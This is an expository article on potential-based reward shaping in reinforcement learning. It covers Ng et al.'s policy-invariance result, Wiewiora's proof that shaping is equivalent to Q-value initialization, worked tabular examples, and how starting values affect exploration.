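# State-action potential-based advice in reinforcement learning and its equivalence to Q-value initialization

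## Q-learning, shaping rewards and potential functions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Potential-based shaping gives the agent hints. The designer assigns each situation a number, its potential, for how promising it is, and the agent gains extra reward for moving to a higher potential and loses reward for moving to a lower one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that hints of this form leave the best behaviour unchanged, even when the hints are bad. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent that keeps a table of value estimates gets the same effect if the table starts at the potentials. With Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan, Wiewiora also extended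 potentials to depend on the action as well as the situation.

### Tasks, policies and Q-values

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s), a reward R(s, a, s′) for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If an agent follows a policy and collects the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is the discounted sum

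r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Tasks may run forever or end in a terminal state. A run from the start to a terminal state is an episode.

The optimal Q-value Q∗(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An agent that had these numbers would need nothing else, since in each state it could take the action with the highest one. They obey the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over the possible next states:

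Q∗(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

At the outset the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards, so it has to estimate. Q-learning keeps a table with one Q-value, Q(s, a), for every state-action pair. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in s′. The algorithm then changes a single entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

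The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the current estimate and a target that consists of the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of this gap each update closes. Because the target includes an estimate, it may be inaccurate early in training. Q-learning still converges to the optimal Q-values from any starting table if α falls at a suitable rate, as Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Convergence also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state.

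Sarsa is closely related to Q-learning, but it uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next instead of the maximum over next actions, so its TD error is r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). It is named after the five items used in each update (s, a, r, s′, a′). The difference matters because agents do not always take the action with the highest Q-value. Under the common ε-greedy rule, for example, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. Sarsa estimates the value of behaving this way, including the random actions, while Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy regardless of how the agent behaves during learning.

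### Sparse rewards and the circling bicycle

Both algorithms start slowly on tasks that give a reward only on success. One example is a corridor ten steps long, with a reward of 1 at the far end, no other rewards, and a Q-table initialized to zero. Until the agent first reaches the end, every TD error is zero, so no entry changes and the agent has no reason to prefer one direction. An agent that picks left or right with equal probability at each step needs 110 moves on average to get there. Q-learning then changes only the entry for the last step, which rises to 0.5 with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the next direct run, the entry for the step before it rises to 0.225. Even if the agent walked straight to the end every time, the entry for the first cell would stay at zero until the tenth arrival. In harder tasks, such as solving a maze or controlling a robot with many joints, random motion may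 practically never reach the goal.

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for progress along the way. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this with a simulated bicycle that had to keep its balance and reach a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a variant of Sarsa that spreads each TD error over recently visited state-action pairs. In the first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected the reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty while heading away.

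Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the problem with a short row of states. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, without discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1. An agent can then gain 1 per round trip by moving back and forth between two neighbouring states, and with enough trips it collects more than it could from any journey to the goal. Circling is therefore optimal under the new rewards, which means the bonus has changed the task.

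This mistake still causes problems for modern learners. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on small grid mazes with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts a neural network's policy directly. In one condition, agents received a bonus whenever they reduced their distance to the goal but no penalty when they increased it. They calculated that an agent could collect a discounted total of about 2.0 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells, with each round trip taking six actions, including turns. That total is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task.

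### The potential-based reward

Ng and colleagues repaired the bonus by making the way back cost what the way out earned. Let Φ be a potential function, which assigns a number to every state. At each transition from s to s′ the agent receives, on top of the task's own reward, the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If successive states in Klassen's row have the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 as before, but a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip therefore earns −2, the same as without any bonus.

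With discounting the argument needs a little more care. Follow the agent along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the shaping rewards, each with its discount:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). The two cancel. So do +γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, because it collapses to its two ends. After N steps only

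γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to nothing as N grows. Over an endless run, then, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). This amount depends on where the path started and on nothing that the agent did afterwards.

The result for Q-values follows at once. Let the path start in state s with action a, and average over everything that can happen next under some policy. Every path in the average has lost the same amount, Φ(s), so the expected return has lost it too. This is true of every policy, hence also of the best one:

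Q∗_shaped(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term does not depend on the action a. Suppose three actions in a state have optimal Q-values of 8, 5 and 2, and the state's potential is 6. In the shaped task their values are 2, −1 and −4, so the first action is still the best and still leads the second by 3 points. The shaped task and the original have the same optimal policies, a property called policy invariance. Since the identity holds for every policy, a nearly optimal policy also falls short of the optimum by the same amount in both tasks, as Klassen points out. This matters in practice because learners rarely end up with an optimal policy.

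Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single transitions in a cycle can carry a positive shaping reward, and that the theorem's guarantee concerns the discounted total. It is therefore slightly wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that potential-based shaping gives no reward for going round in a cycle. For example, if γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still in a state with Φ = −1 receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 at each step. If it stays there forever, the discounted sum is 1. An agent that starts in the same state and reaches a goal with potential zero also collects a discounted sum of 1, and standing still earns no more in total than any other course of action.

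### Why only potentials are safe in general

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without assumptions about the task's dynamics or rewards, adding a potential-based reward is the only change of this kind, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, that is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies. For any bonus that does not come from a potential, some combination of transition probabilities and task rewards makes the agent learn a suboptimal policy. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, as a little extra reward for the last step into the goal would be in the corridor.

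This is roughly because two paths from the same state can collect different total bonuses if the bonus does not come from a potential. One can then build a task in which the agent must choose between these paths, and the path with the smaller total bonus earns more of the original reward, but by less than the difference in bonuses. With the bonus added, the agent takes the worse path.

The original proof assumes nothing about the dynamics, so any state may lead to any other in a single step. A designer usually knows more than that. In a grid world, for example, the designer may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent cannot jump across the map. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that, in a large class of cases, such knowledge does not make other kinds of bonus safe. The result allows the designer to know that certain transitions are impossible.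 It requires only that, where a state can lead to two different successors, different actions could bring them about, so that the agent may have some control over which one it reaches. Under that condition, potential-based bonuses are still the only additive bonuses that preserve the optimal policies in every task consistent with what the designer knows. Stronger assumptions do allow other forms, as Bahrpeyma notes, but the guarantee then depends on those assumptions.

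### Terminal states

In the derivation above, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) disappeared because the run never ended. In an episode that stops after N steps it stays, and the agent's actions influence both where the episode stops and when. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. From a state with potential zero, one action ends the episode with a reward of 0 and the other ends it with a reward of 100. The first terminal state has a potential of 1000 and the second a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9 the agent receives:

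- potentials of 1000 and 10: 0 + 0.9 × 1000 = **900** for the first action, 100 + 0.9 × 10 = **109** for the second
- both potentials set to zero: **0** for the first action, **100** for the second

In the first line, shaping changes which action is best, and in this example it does so for every γ above 10/99. Setting the potential of terminal states to zero removes the leftover term and restores the original task's ranking of the actions. The last shaping reward then cancels whatever potential the agent had gained or lost. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but found that this only moves the problem one step back, to the states just before the end.

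The rule is still needed with a single terminal state when γ is below 1. If the goal has a positive potential, the leftover is larger the sooner the agent arrives, and if the potential is negative, the agent benefits from delay. Time limits are more debatable. Grześ counts any state in which an episode stops as terminal for that episode, even if it stopped only because time ran out, and would set its potential to zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the ordinary potential when time ran out. With a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the leftover is then at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential. That is small enough to ignore in most tasks, but the leftover could be too large to ignore with a limit of 20 steps.

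### Before convergence

These results concern the task's optimal policies, but the purpose of shaping is to learn such a policy sooner. Ng and colleagues reported substantial reductions in learning time. In one of their experiments, as Klassen describes it, an agent crossed a grid, receiving a reward of −1 per step, and its moves succeeded with probability 0.8. The potential was minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is a fair estimate of the return attainable from each state. If the potential equals the optimal return, the best attainable return in the shaped task is zero from every state. Ng and colleagues took this as a reason to look for potentials close to the optimal return.

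A potential that looks sensible may not speed up learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials in a maze where a line of lava with one gap lay between start and goal. One was based on the shortest walkable route and the other on straight-line distance. Both leave the optimal policy essentially unchanged. Agents with the shortest-route potential learned faster than agents without shaping, whereas the straight-line potential brought no detectable gain and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training. The rule that terminal states have zero potential helps to explain the deaths. Lava ends the episode and all other potentials are negative, so stepping into lava earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway along the route, this reward is about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same amount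 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so a fully trained agent would not be misled, but an agent that has barely begun to learn encounters the larger immediate reward first.

Bahrpeyma separates two questions about shaping: whether a solution to the shaped task also solves the original, and whether the shaped task is easier to solve. The 1999 theorem settles the first question for fixed potentials. It does not establish how the shaping rewards affect the Q-values, and therefore the agent's choices, before convergence.

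## Two table learners: one given shaping rewards, one started at the potential

Wiewiora worked out what happens before convergence by following two tabular learners update by update. Both run Q-learning on the same task. The shaped learner starts from an arbitrary table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in addition to each task reward. The initialized learner starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. If Q₀ is all zeros, the initialized learner's entries for each state s all start at Φ(s). In the formulas below, a prime after Q or δ marks the initialized learner.

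### The first theorem: equal updates

An experience consists of a state s, an action a, the task reward r and the next state s′. When the two learners process the same experience, their TD errors are

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

δ′ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

To compare them, Wiewiora splits every table entry into its starting value and the total change since then, ΔQ:

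Q(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + ΔQ(s, a)

Q′(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) + ΔQ′(s, a)

The first theorem states that if both learners process the same sequence of experiences, ΔQ and ΔQ′ are equal for every state-action pair at every point in the sequence.

The proof is by induction. Before the first experience, both changes are zero everywhere. Suppose that they are still equal after some number of experiences, and let the next one arrive. Since ΔQ′ equals ΔQ so far, the initialized learner's TD error is

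δ′ = r + γ maxₐ′ [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s, a)

The potential Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it raises all the candidates for the maximum by the same amount and can move outside:

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ [Q₀(s′, a′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a)

The sum in square brackets is the shaped learner's Q(s′, a′), and the last two terms add up to −Q(s, a) for the same learner, so δ′ = δ. Both learners multiply this error by the same learning rate and add the result to the same entry, so their accumulated changes are still equal after the update.

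Both updates include the terms γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s). The shaped learner receives both as part of its reward. The initialized learner gets γΦ(s′) when it looks up and discounts the value of the next state, and −Φ(s) when it subtracts its current estimate.

After every update, Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s). *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) proves the result in this form and allows the learning rate to change between steps, as long as both learners use the same rate at each step. The proof does not cover neural networks, which the robot arms in that work used to learn. The previous section showed that the optimal Q-values of the shaped and original tasks also differ by Φ(s). The theorem adds that the two tables differ by exactly this amount from the first update onwards, even while their values are still inaccurate.

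Because Q₀ is arbitrary, a designer can also cancel the shaping by starting the shaped learner at −Φ(s). It then makes the same updates as a learner that starts at zero and gets no shaping rewards. For a table learner, a change of starting values can therefore reproduce or cancel the effect of any fixed potential.

### A run worked by hand

The example task has two ordinary states, A and B, and a terminal state G. Moving right leads from A to B and from B to G. Moving left leads from B to A, and in A it has no effect. Entering G gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.5, and the potentials are Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(G) = 0. The shaped learner's table starts at zero, while the initialized learner's starts at 0.9 for both actions in A and at 1 for both actions in B.

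Suppose the agent goes from A to B, turns back, goes to B again, turns back once more, and then walks through B to G. When it first turns back, the shaped learner receives 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 and all its table entries are still zero, so its TD error is −0.19. The initialized learner receives no reward. It compares the discounted value of A, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, with its current estimate of 1, and its TD error is also −0.19. The whole run looks like this:

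| Step | Shaping reward | TD error, both learners | Updated entry, shaped | Updated entry, initialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2. B to A | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.095 | 0.905 |
| 3. A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4. B to A | −0.19 | −0.095 | −0.1425 | 0.8575 |
| 5. A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 6. B to G | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last step, the shaped learner gets the task's reward of 1 and a shaping reward of −1, so it has nothing to learn from reaching the goal. The initialized learner already estimates a return of 1, which is what it gets. If the agent keeps turning back now and then, the entry for going left in B approaches −0.19 in the shaped learner's table and 0.81 in the initialized learner's. The true optimal Q-value is 0.81, because going left leads to A, where the best attainable return is 0.9, and this return is discounted by one step. The potential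 has to be added to the shaped learner's entries to get the original task's values.

The steps to the right produce no TD errors because these potentials equal the best attainable returns. The learners also agree when the potentials are inaccurate. With the misleading potential Φ(B) = 0.2, for example, both get a TD error of −0.72 on their first step from A to B and 0.8 on their first step from B to G.

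### The second theorem: equal choices

Equal updates would matter little if the learners chose different actions, because their experiences would soon differ. Whether they do depends on how they use Q-values to choose actions. Wiewiora calls a policy advantage-based if the probability of each action depends only on the differences between the Q-values in the current state. Adding the same number to all of these Q-values therefore doesn't change the probabilities. The second theorem is that two learners with the same experiences and the same advantage-based policy have identical probabilities for their next action. This follows immediately because their Q-values in state s differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action.

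The greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, is advantage-based because adding the same amount to every action's value doesn't change which is highest. The same holds for ε-greedy. Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the agent favours high values. Adding Φ(s) to every Q-value in state s multiplies each of these terms by exp(Φ(s)/τ). This factor cancels when the terms are divided by their sum, so the probabilities stay the same.

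After the run above, the shaped learner values right at 0 and left at −0.1425 in B, and the initialized learner values them at 1 and 0.8575. The gap is 0.1425 for both. Under softmax with τ = 0.1, both go right with probability 0.81. Under ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, where the random action may also be the best one, both go right with probability 0.95.

Some action-selection rules depend on the absolute level of the Q-values, such as choosing each action with probability proportional to its Q-value. Under this rule, the initialized learner would go right in B with probability 1/1.8575, or about 0.54, while the shaped learner would go left with probability 1. Such rules are rare, and Wiewiora notes that almost all policies in reinforcement learning are advantage-based.

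Only the step from equal updates to equal behaviour needs this condition. The 1999 theorem compares optimal policies and makes no assumption about how an agent picks actions while it learns. Wiewiora's first theorem takes the experiences as given, however the actions were chosen. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) is therefore too broad when it attaches the condition to the 1999 proof, Wiewiora's proof and all later proofs about potential-based shaping.

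### From one step to the whole learning process

Both theorems assume that the two learners have the same sequence of experiences. In practice, two learners explore at random and will usually have different experiences. This may be why *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), which derives potentials from recorded behaviour, calls the conditions of the equivalence "unrealistically strict" before restating the result for a fixed sequence of samples. However, assuming a shared sequence does not limit the result for a table learner with an advantage-based policy.

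Take any possible history of states, actions and rewards up to some moment, and ask how likely each learner is to produce it. Both start in the same state, or draw their start from the same distribution. If a certain history is equally likely for both so far, then the probability that it continues with action a, task reward r and next state s′ is the product of three numbers:

- the probability of the history so far, which is equal by assumption
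- the probability that the learner chooses a after this history, which is equal by the two theorems
- the probability that the environment answers with r and s′, which does not depend on the learner's table

The longer history is therefore also equally likely for both learners. By induction, this is true of every history, so the two learning processes have the same distribution.

Any measure of their behavior therefore has the same distribution for both learners, such as the number of steps before the first success or the task reward collected in the fiftieth episode. They are also equally likely to still be stuck after a thousand episodes. One learner may do better than the other in a single run, but only by luck. If both use the same random numbers, they take the same actions, except in rare cases where rounding breaks a tie between two actions differently. Comparing their actions is therefore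 a convenient way to test whether the shaping is implemented correctly.

### Sarsa, eligibility traces and soft Q-learning

Wiewiora proved the theorems for Q-learning and stated that they extend to Sarsa and other TD methods, with or without eligibility traces. They extend because the proof uses only one property of the maximum, which is that adding a constant to all the Q-values of a state adds the same constant to the learner's estimate for that state. The proof therefore works for any rule for valuing the next state that has this property.

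Sarsa uses the Q-value of the action the agent chooses next. This value is higher by Φ(s′) in the initialized learner's table, whichever action the agent chooses, so the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Sarsa(λ), the method used in the bicycle experiments, spreads each TD error over recent steps with eligibility traces. Each state-action pair has a trace, a number that goes up when the agent visits the pair and is multiplied by γλ at every step afterwards. The learner changes each table entry by the product of α, the current TD error and the entry's trace. The traces depend on which pairs the agent visited and when, so they are the same for both learners, and so are the changes. In the example, with λ = 0.8, the trace for going right in A has shrunk from 1 to 0.72 by the time the agent first turns back in B. The error of −0.19 then lowers the entry for going right in A by 0.0684 in both tables.

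Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, gave a full proof for another relative, soft Q-learning. This method rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour random as well as for collecting reward, and so it learns a policy that mixes actions. In place of the maximum it uses, in the simplest version,

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

This is a smooth version of the maximum that also takes the lower-valued actions into account. If every Q-value in s rises by Φ(s), each exponential is multiplied by exp(Φ(s)), so the logarithm of their sum also rises by Φ(s). The agent picks action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is a softmax rule and therefore advantage-based. Xiao and colleagues restrict their result to tabular learners with the same experiences and learning rate.

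An update that depends on a fixed level of value lacks the required property. For example, shaping and initialization are not equivalent for the algorithm in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, which combines shaping with bonuses for rarely tried actions and caps each state's value at the state's potential. Suppose that a state's potential is 1 and its highest Q-value in the shaped learner's table is 0.2. The cap has no effect, so the state's value is 0.2. The corresponding entry in the initialized learner's table is 1.2, so the cap reduces the state's value to 1. The two values differ by 0.8 instead of 1, and after the next update that uses them, the tables will no longer differ by exactly the potential.

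### Breaking the other conditions

Besides a suitable update rule and an advantage-based policy, the equivalence needs a fixed potential, matching learning rates and discount factors, and a potential of zero at terminal states. The example shows what goes wrong without each of these.

The equivalence depends on the potential staying fixed. Suppose the designer lowers Φ(A) from 0.9 to 0.5 after the agent's first step. When the agent turns back, the shaped learner gets a TD error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.55. The initialized learner still gets −0.19, because its starting values used the original potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) recall in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping with a changing potential can still preserve the optimal policy, but no simple change of starting values reproduces its effect on learning.

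Both learners must use the same learning rate. If the shaped learner uses α = 0.5 and the initialized learner uses α = 0.1, the first turn back changes their entries by −0.095 and −0.019, and the second then produces TD errors of −0.095 and −0.171. The rate can fall with visits to a state-action pair, because the same history gives both learners the same counts.

The equivalence requires the shaping reward and the update to use the same discount factor. Designers sometimes leave γ out of the shaping reward and use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The shaped learner then gets 0.1 for moving from A to B and −0.1 for moving back, while the initialized learner's first TD errors for those moves remain 0 and −0.19.

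*A terminal potential of zero.* Suppose instead that Φ(G) is 0.5. On the first step into G, the shaped learner's TD error is 1 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.45. The initialized learner's TD error is 0, because the episode ends at G and the value of G is therefore taken as zero. Fixing that value at 0.5 would restore the agreement, but both learners would then be solving the wrong task, one in which reaching G gives a reward of 1.45.

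Müller and Kudenko derive from this connection the rule that terminal states must have zero potential, because their Q-values must be zero. When a time limit cuts an episode short, the equivalence depends on how the learner treats the last state. Some programs treat the cut-off as a true ending and leave the next state's value out of the target, so the shaping reward must leave out that state's potential too. Others keep the discounted value in the target because the task could have continued. The initialized learner's target then contains γΦ(s′), and the shaped learner needs the ordinary potential to match it.

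### Several agents

Q-learning's convergence guarantee assumes that the environment behaves the same way throughout. That assumption fails when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment includes others whose behaviour keeps changing. Wiewiora's proof doesn't use the assumption, because it only compares how two tables update on the same list of experiences, wherever the list comes from.

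*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the proof to multiple agents. Each agent keeps a table for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. With n agents, an experience has 2n + 2 items: the state, everyone's action, everyone's reward and the next state. Each agent updates its table using only its own action and reward, so the induction works as before. Given the same joint history, an agent behaves in the same way whether it receives shaping rewards or its table starts at the potential. The other agents therefore face the same behaviour in both cases, and the whole group learns in the same way.

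Starting values matter more when several agents learn together. Under the usual conditions, a single Q-learner converges to the optimal Q-values from any start, so a poor potential slows learning but doesn't change the final result. With several agents, the goal is typically a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko showed that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. But a game can have several equilibria, and which one the agents reach may depend on their starting values.

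Devlin and Kudenko's experiment used a small coordination game. The first agent decides whether the pair takes a safe branch, which pays 9, or a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents choose a or b at the same time. They gain 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they differ. The game has three equilibria: taking the safe branch, matching on a and matching on b. Pairs of ε-greedy Q-learners played the game for 100,000 episodes, with 100 runs per condition. One potential function was highest in the state after a match, and another was highest in the state after a mismatch.

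| Condition | Runs that ended in a match on the risky branch |
|---|---|
| No shaping | 72% |
| Potential highest after a match | 100% |
| Potential highest after a mismatch | 0% |

With the bad potential, the agents instead settled on the safe branch, an equilibrium with a lower reward. They settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for the unshaped agents, so fast convergence did not indicate a good potential here. Even with this potential they did not mismatch permanently, but they did when given an extra, non-potential-based reward of 30 for entering the mismatch state.

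The experiment compared shaped agents with unshaped ones but included none that started at the potentials. The theorem implies that such agents would end up with the same percentages as the shaped ones, provided the potential is zero where an episode ends. Grześ shows that breaking this condition can also change the equilibria. If the same game stops as soon as the agents reach an outcome, and the mismatch state keeps a large enough potential, mismatching becomes an equilibrium that the original game did not have. Without discounting, any potential above 20 is enough, because −10 plus the potential then exceeds the 10 that the agents get for a match.

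### Wiewiora's advice

Wiewiora concluded that when the states are discrete, designers should initialize the Q-values with the potential function and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. This produces the same behaviour as shaping with fewer chances for error, because the program doesn't have to compute an extra reward at each step, keep a second discount factor consistent with the first, or handle the last transition of an episode as a special case. The table also directly estimates returns in the original task. The designer doesn't need to list all the states in advance, since the program can use the potential function to fill in a state's entries when the agent first encounters it.

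The advice does not make the potential easier to choose. Starting values strongly affect how fast an agent finds a goal, and Wiewiora warned that a badly chosen potential can slow learning for the same reason badly chosen starting values can.

Wiewiora was more cautious about continuous states, such as the position and speed of a car. An agent cannot keep a separate entry for every such state, so it has to use a more restricted representation of values, which may be unable to reproduce a given potential function at the start. A shaping reward can use any function of the state, even one the agent's representation cannot express. Wiewiora thought shaping might still offer some benefit here and left the analysis to future research.

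## Starting values and exploration in a table

Researchers had studied how starting values affect exploration well before 2003, and Wiewiora's equivalence means their results also apply to potentials. A starting value is optimistic if it is above the value the learner will converge to, and pessimistic if it is below.

*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives a small example of why starting values matter. An agent makes one choice per episode. Going left gives a reward of 0.1 and going right gives a reward of 1. The agent is greedy, its table starts at zero, and it breaks ties at random. With probability 0.5 it goes left first, which raises the entry for left above zero while the entry for right stays at zero, so it goes left forever. A bonus for trying new actions doesn't help, because the agent only gets it for actions it takes, and a bonus for going left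 raises the entry for left even further.

A potential can help because it affects the agent's choices before the agent has tried anything. Suppose the state has a potential of 2. Each episode ends after one move, so the shaping reward is always −2, and the agent behaves as if both entries had started at 2. Both rewards are below 2, so whichever action the agent tries first, it goes on to try the other. With a learning rate of 0.5, it goes left exactly twice and right ever after. A potential of 0.5 works even better. The reward for going left is below 0.5 and the reward for going right is above it, so the agent goes left at most once. With a potential of −1, half of the agents still get stuck going left.

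### Reaching a goal for the first time

Earlier work had concluded that when only reaching the goal is rewarded, an uninformed learner needs exponential time to find it, even in deterministic tasks, unless the designer augments the learning method. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that polynomial time is enough if the designer either penalizes every action or changes the starting values.

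The difference can be very large. For example, an agent might have to cross twenty rooms in a row to reach a goal behind the last one. The first room has one door, which leads to the second. Every other room has two doors, one leading onwards and one leading back to the first room. If the table starts at zero and only the goal gives a reward, the agent picks doors at random until it first reaches the goal, as in the corridor described earlier. It needs 19 correct choices in a row, which takes about 1.6 million moves on average, and each additional room roughly doubles this number. Pessimistic starting values don't always slow the agent this much. In the corridor, where a wrong move only takes the agent one step back, the average number of moves grows with the square of the corridor's length.

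Now let every move cost 1 and leave the table at zero. Zero is optimistic here because all true returns are negative. Each move makes the chosen door look worse, which pushes the agent towards doors it has tried less often. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, analysed a greedy Q-learner of this kind with a learning rate of 1. Without discounting, a short calculation shows why it can't wander for long. Write U(s) for the highest entry in state s. Each move replaces that entry with −1 + U(s′), so the sum of the whole table changes by

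U(s′) − U(s) − 1

The U terms telescope over a run, as the potentials did in the shaped return, so after t moves the table's entries sum to U(s_t) − t, where s_t is the current state. Since U(s_t) is never positive, t is at most minus that sum. No entry can fall below its true value, because each new entry is −1 plus a value that was not too low. With n states, no true value is below −n, so if the table has e entries, the agent must reach the goal within e × n moves. The rooms have 39 doors and there are 21 states including the goal, so the agent needs at most 819 moves, however it breaks ties.

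If no two actions in a state lead to the same next state, each state has at most n actions and the table has at most n² entries. This gives the bound Koenig and Simmons report, which grows with n³. They also showed that the worst case over all tasks grows at least this fast for any method that has to try an action to learn its effect. A learner that builds a map can still do much better on some tasks, needing n² moves where Q-learning may need n³.

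These results assume that actions have fixed outcomes, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always knows its state. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a shaped task. In its example, a Q-table initialized to zero is pessimistic under the original rewards but optimistic under the shaped ones. Shaping reduces the number of episodes an ε-greedy learner needs from exponential to polynomial in the episode length. Random actions don't explain this improvement, because the learner also takes them without shaping.

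### Random outcomes

The bound on the number of moves depends on no entry falling below its true value. When outcomes are random, a few unlucky tries can push the best action's entry too low, and a greedy agent may never try that action again. Lim and DeJong (2005), in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, proved a weaker property for this case. If the table starts optimistic and the learning rate is constant and small enough, then after each update, with probability at least 1 − δ, no entry is more than η below its optimal Q-value. The learning rate has to satisfy

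α ≤ 2η²(1 − γ)² / (V² ln(2/δ))

where V is the largest possible size of a return. This is a severe restriction. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9, η = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, α can be no more than about 0.000014. Lim and DeJong used 0.05 in their own experiments, so the proof supports the use of optimism without covering the learners they tested.

Starting values still had a large effect in the experiments. In one task, the agent started in the middle of a chain with a reward of 10 at one end and 1 at the other. Only one action led towards the 10, and it failed a fifth of the time, sending the agent back. All the other actions led towards the 1 and almost always worked. Pessimistic ε-greedy learners quickly settled on the reward of 1 and took an extremely long time to abandon it. Even a learner that acted at random found the better policy sooner. The optimistic learner was faster than all of them,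 by a factor that grew exponentially with the length of the chain.

In a simpler task with a single goal, however, a learner with low but non-zero random starting values did better than the optimistic one. This was because the task had no inferior goal to get stuck on, and the optimistic learner needed many updates to bring its values down.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A designer can make a table optimistic without touching it, by subtracting a constant from every reward. Suppose the designer adds c to each reward. A potential with the same value Φ in every state gives the shaping reward γΦ − Φ, and this equals c if

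Φ = c/(γ − 1)

The denominator is negative, so a positive c corresponds to a negative potential. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.1 to every reward has the same effect as lowering every starting entry by 10, and subtracting 0.1 is equivalent to raising them by 10.

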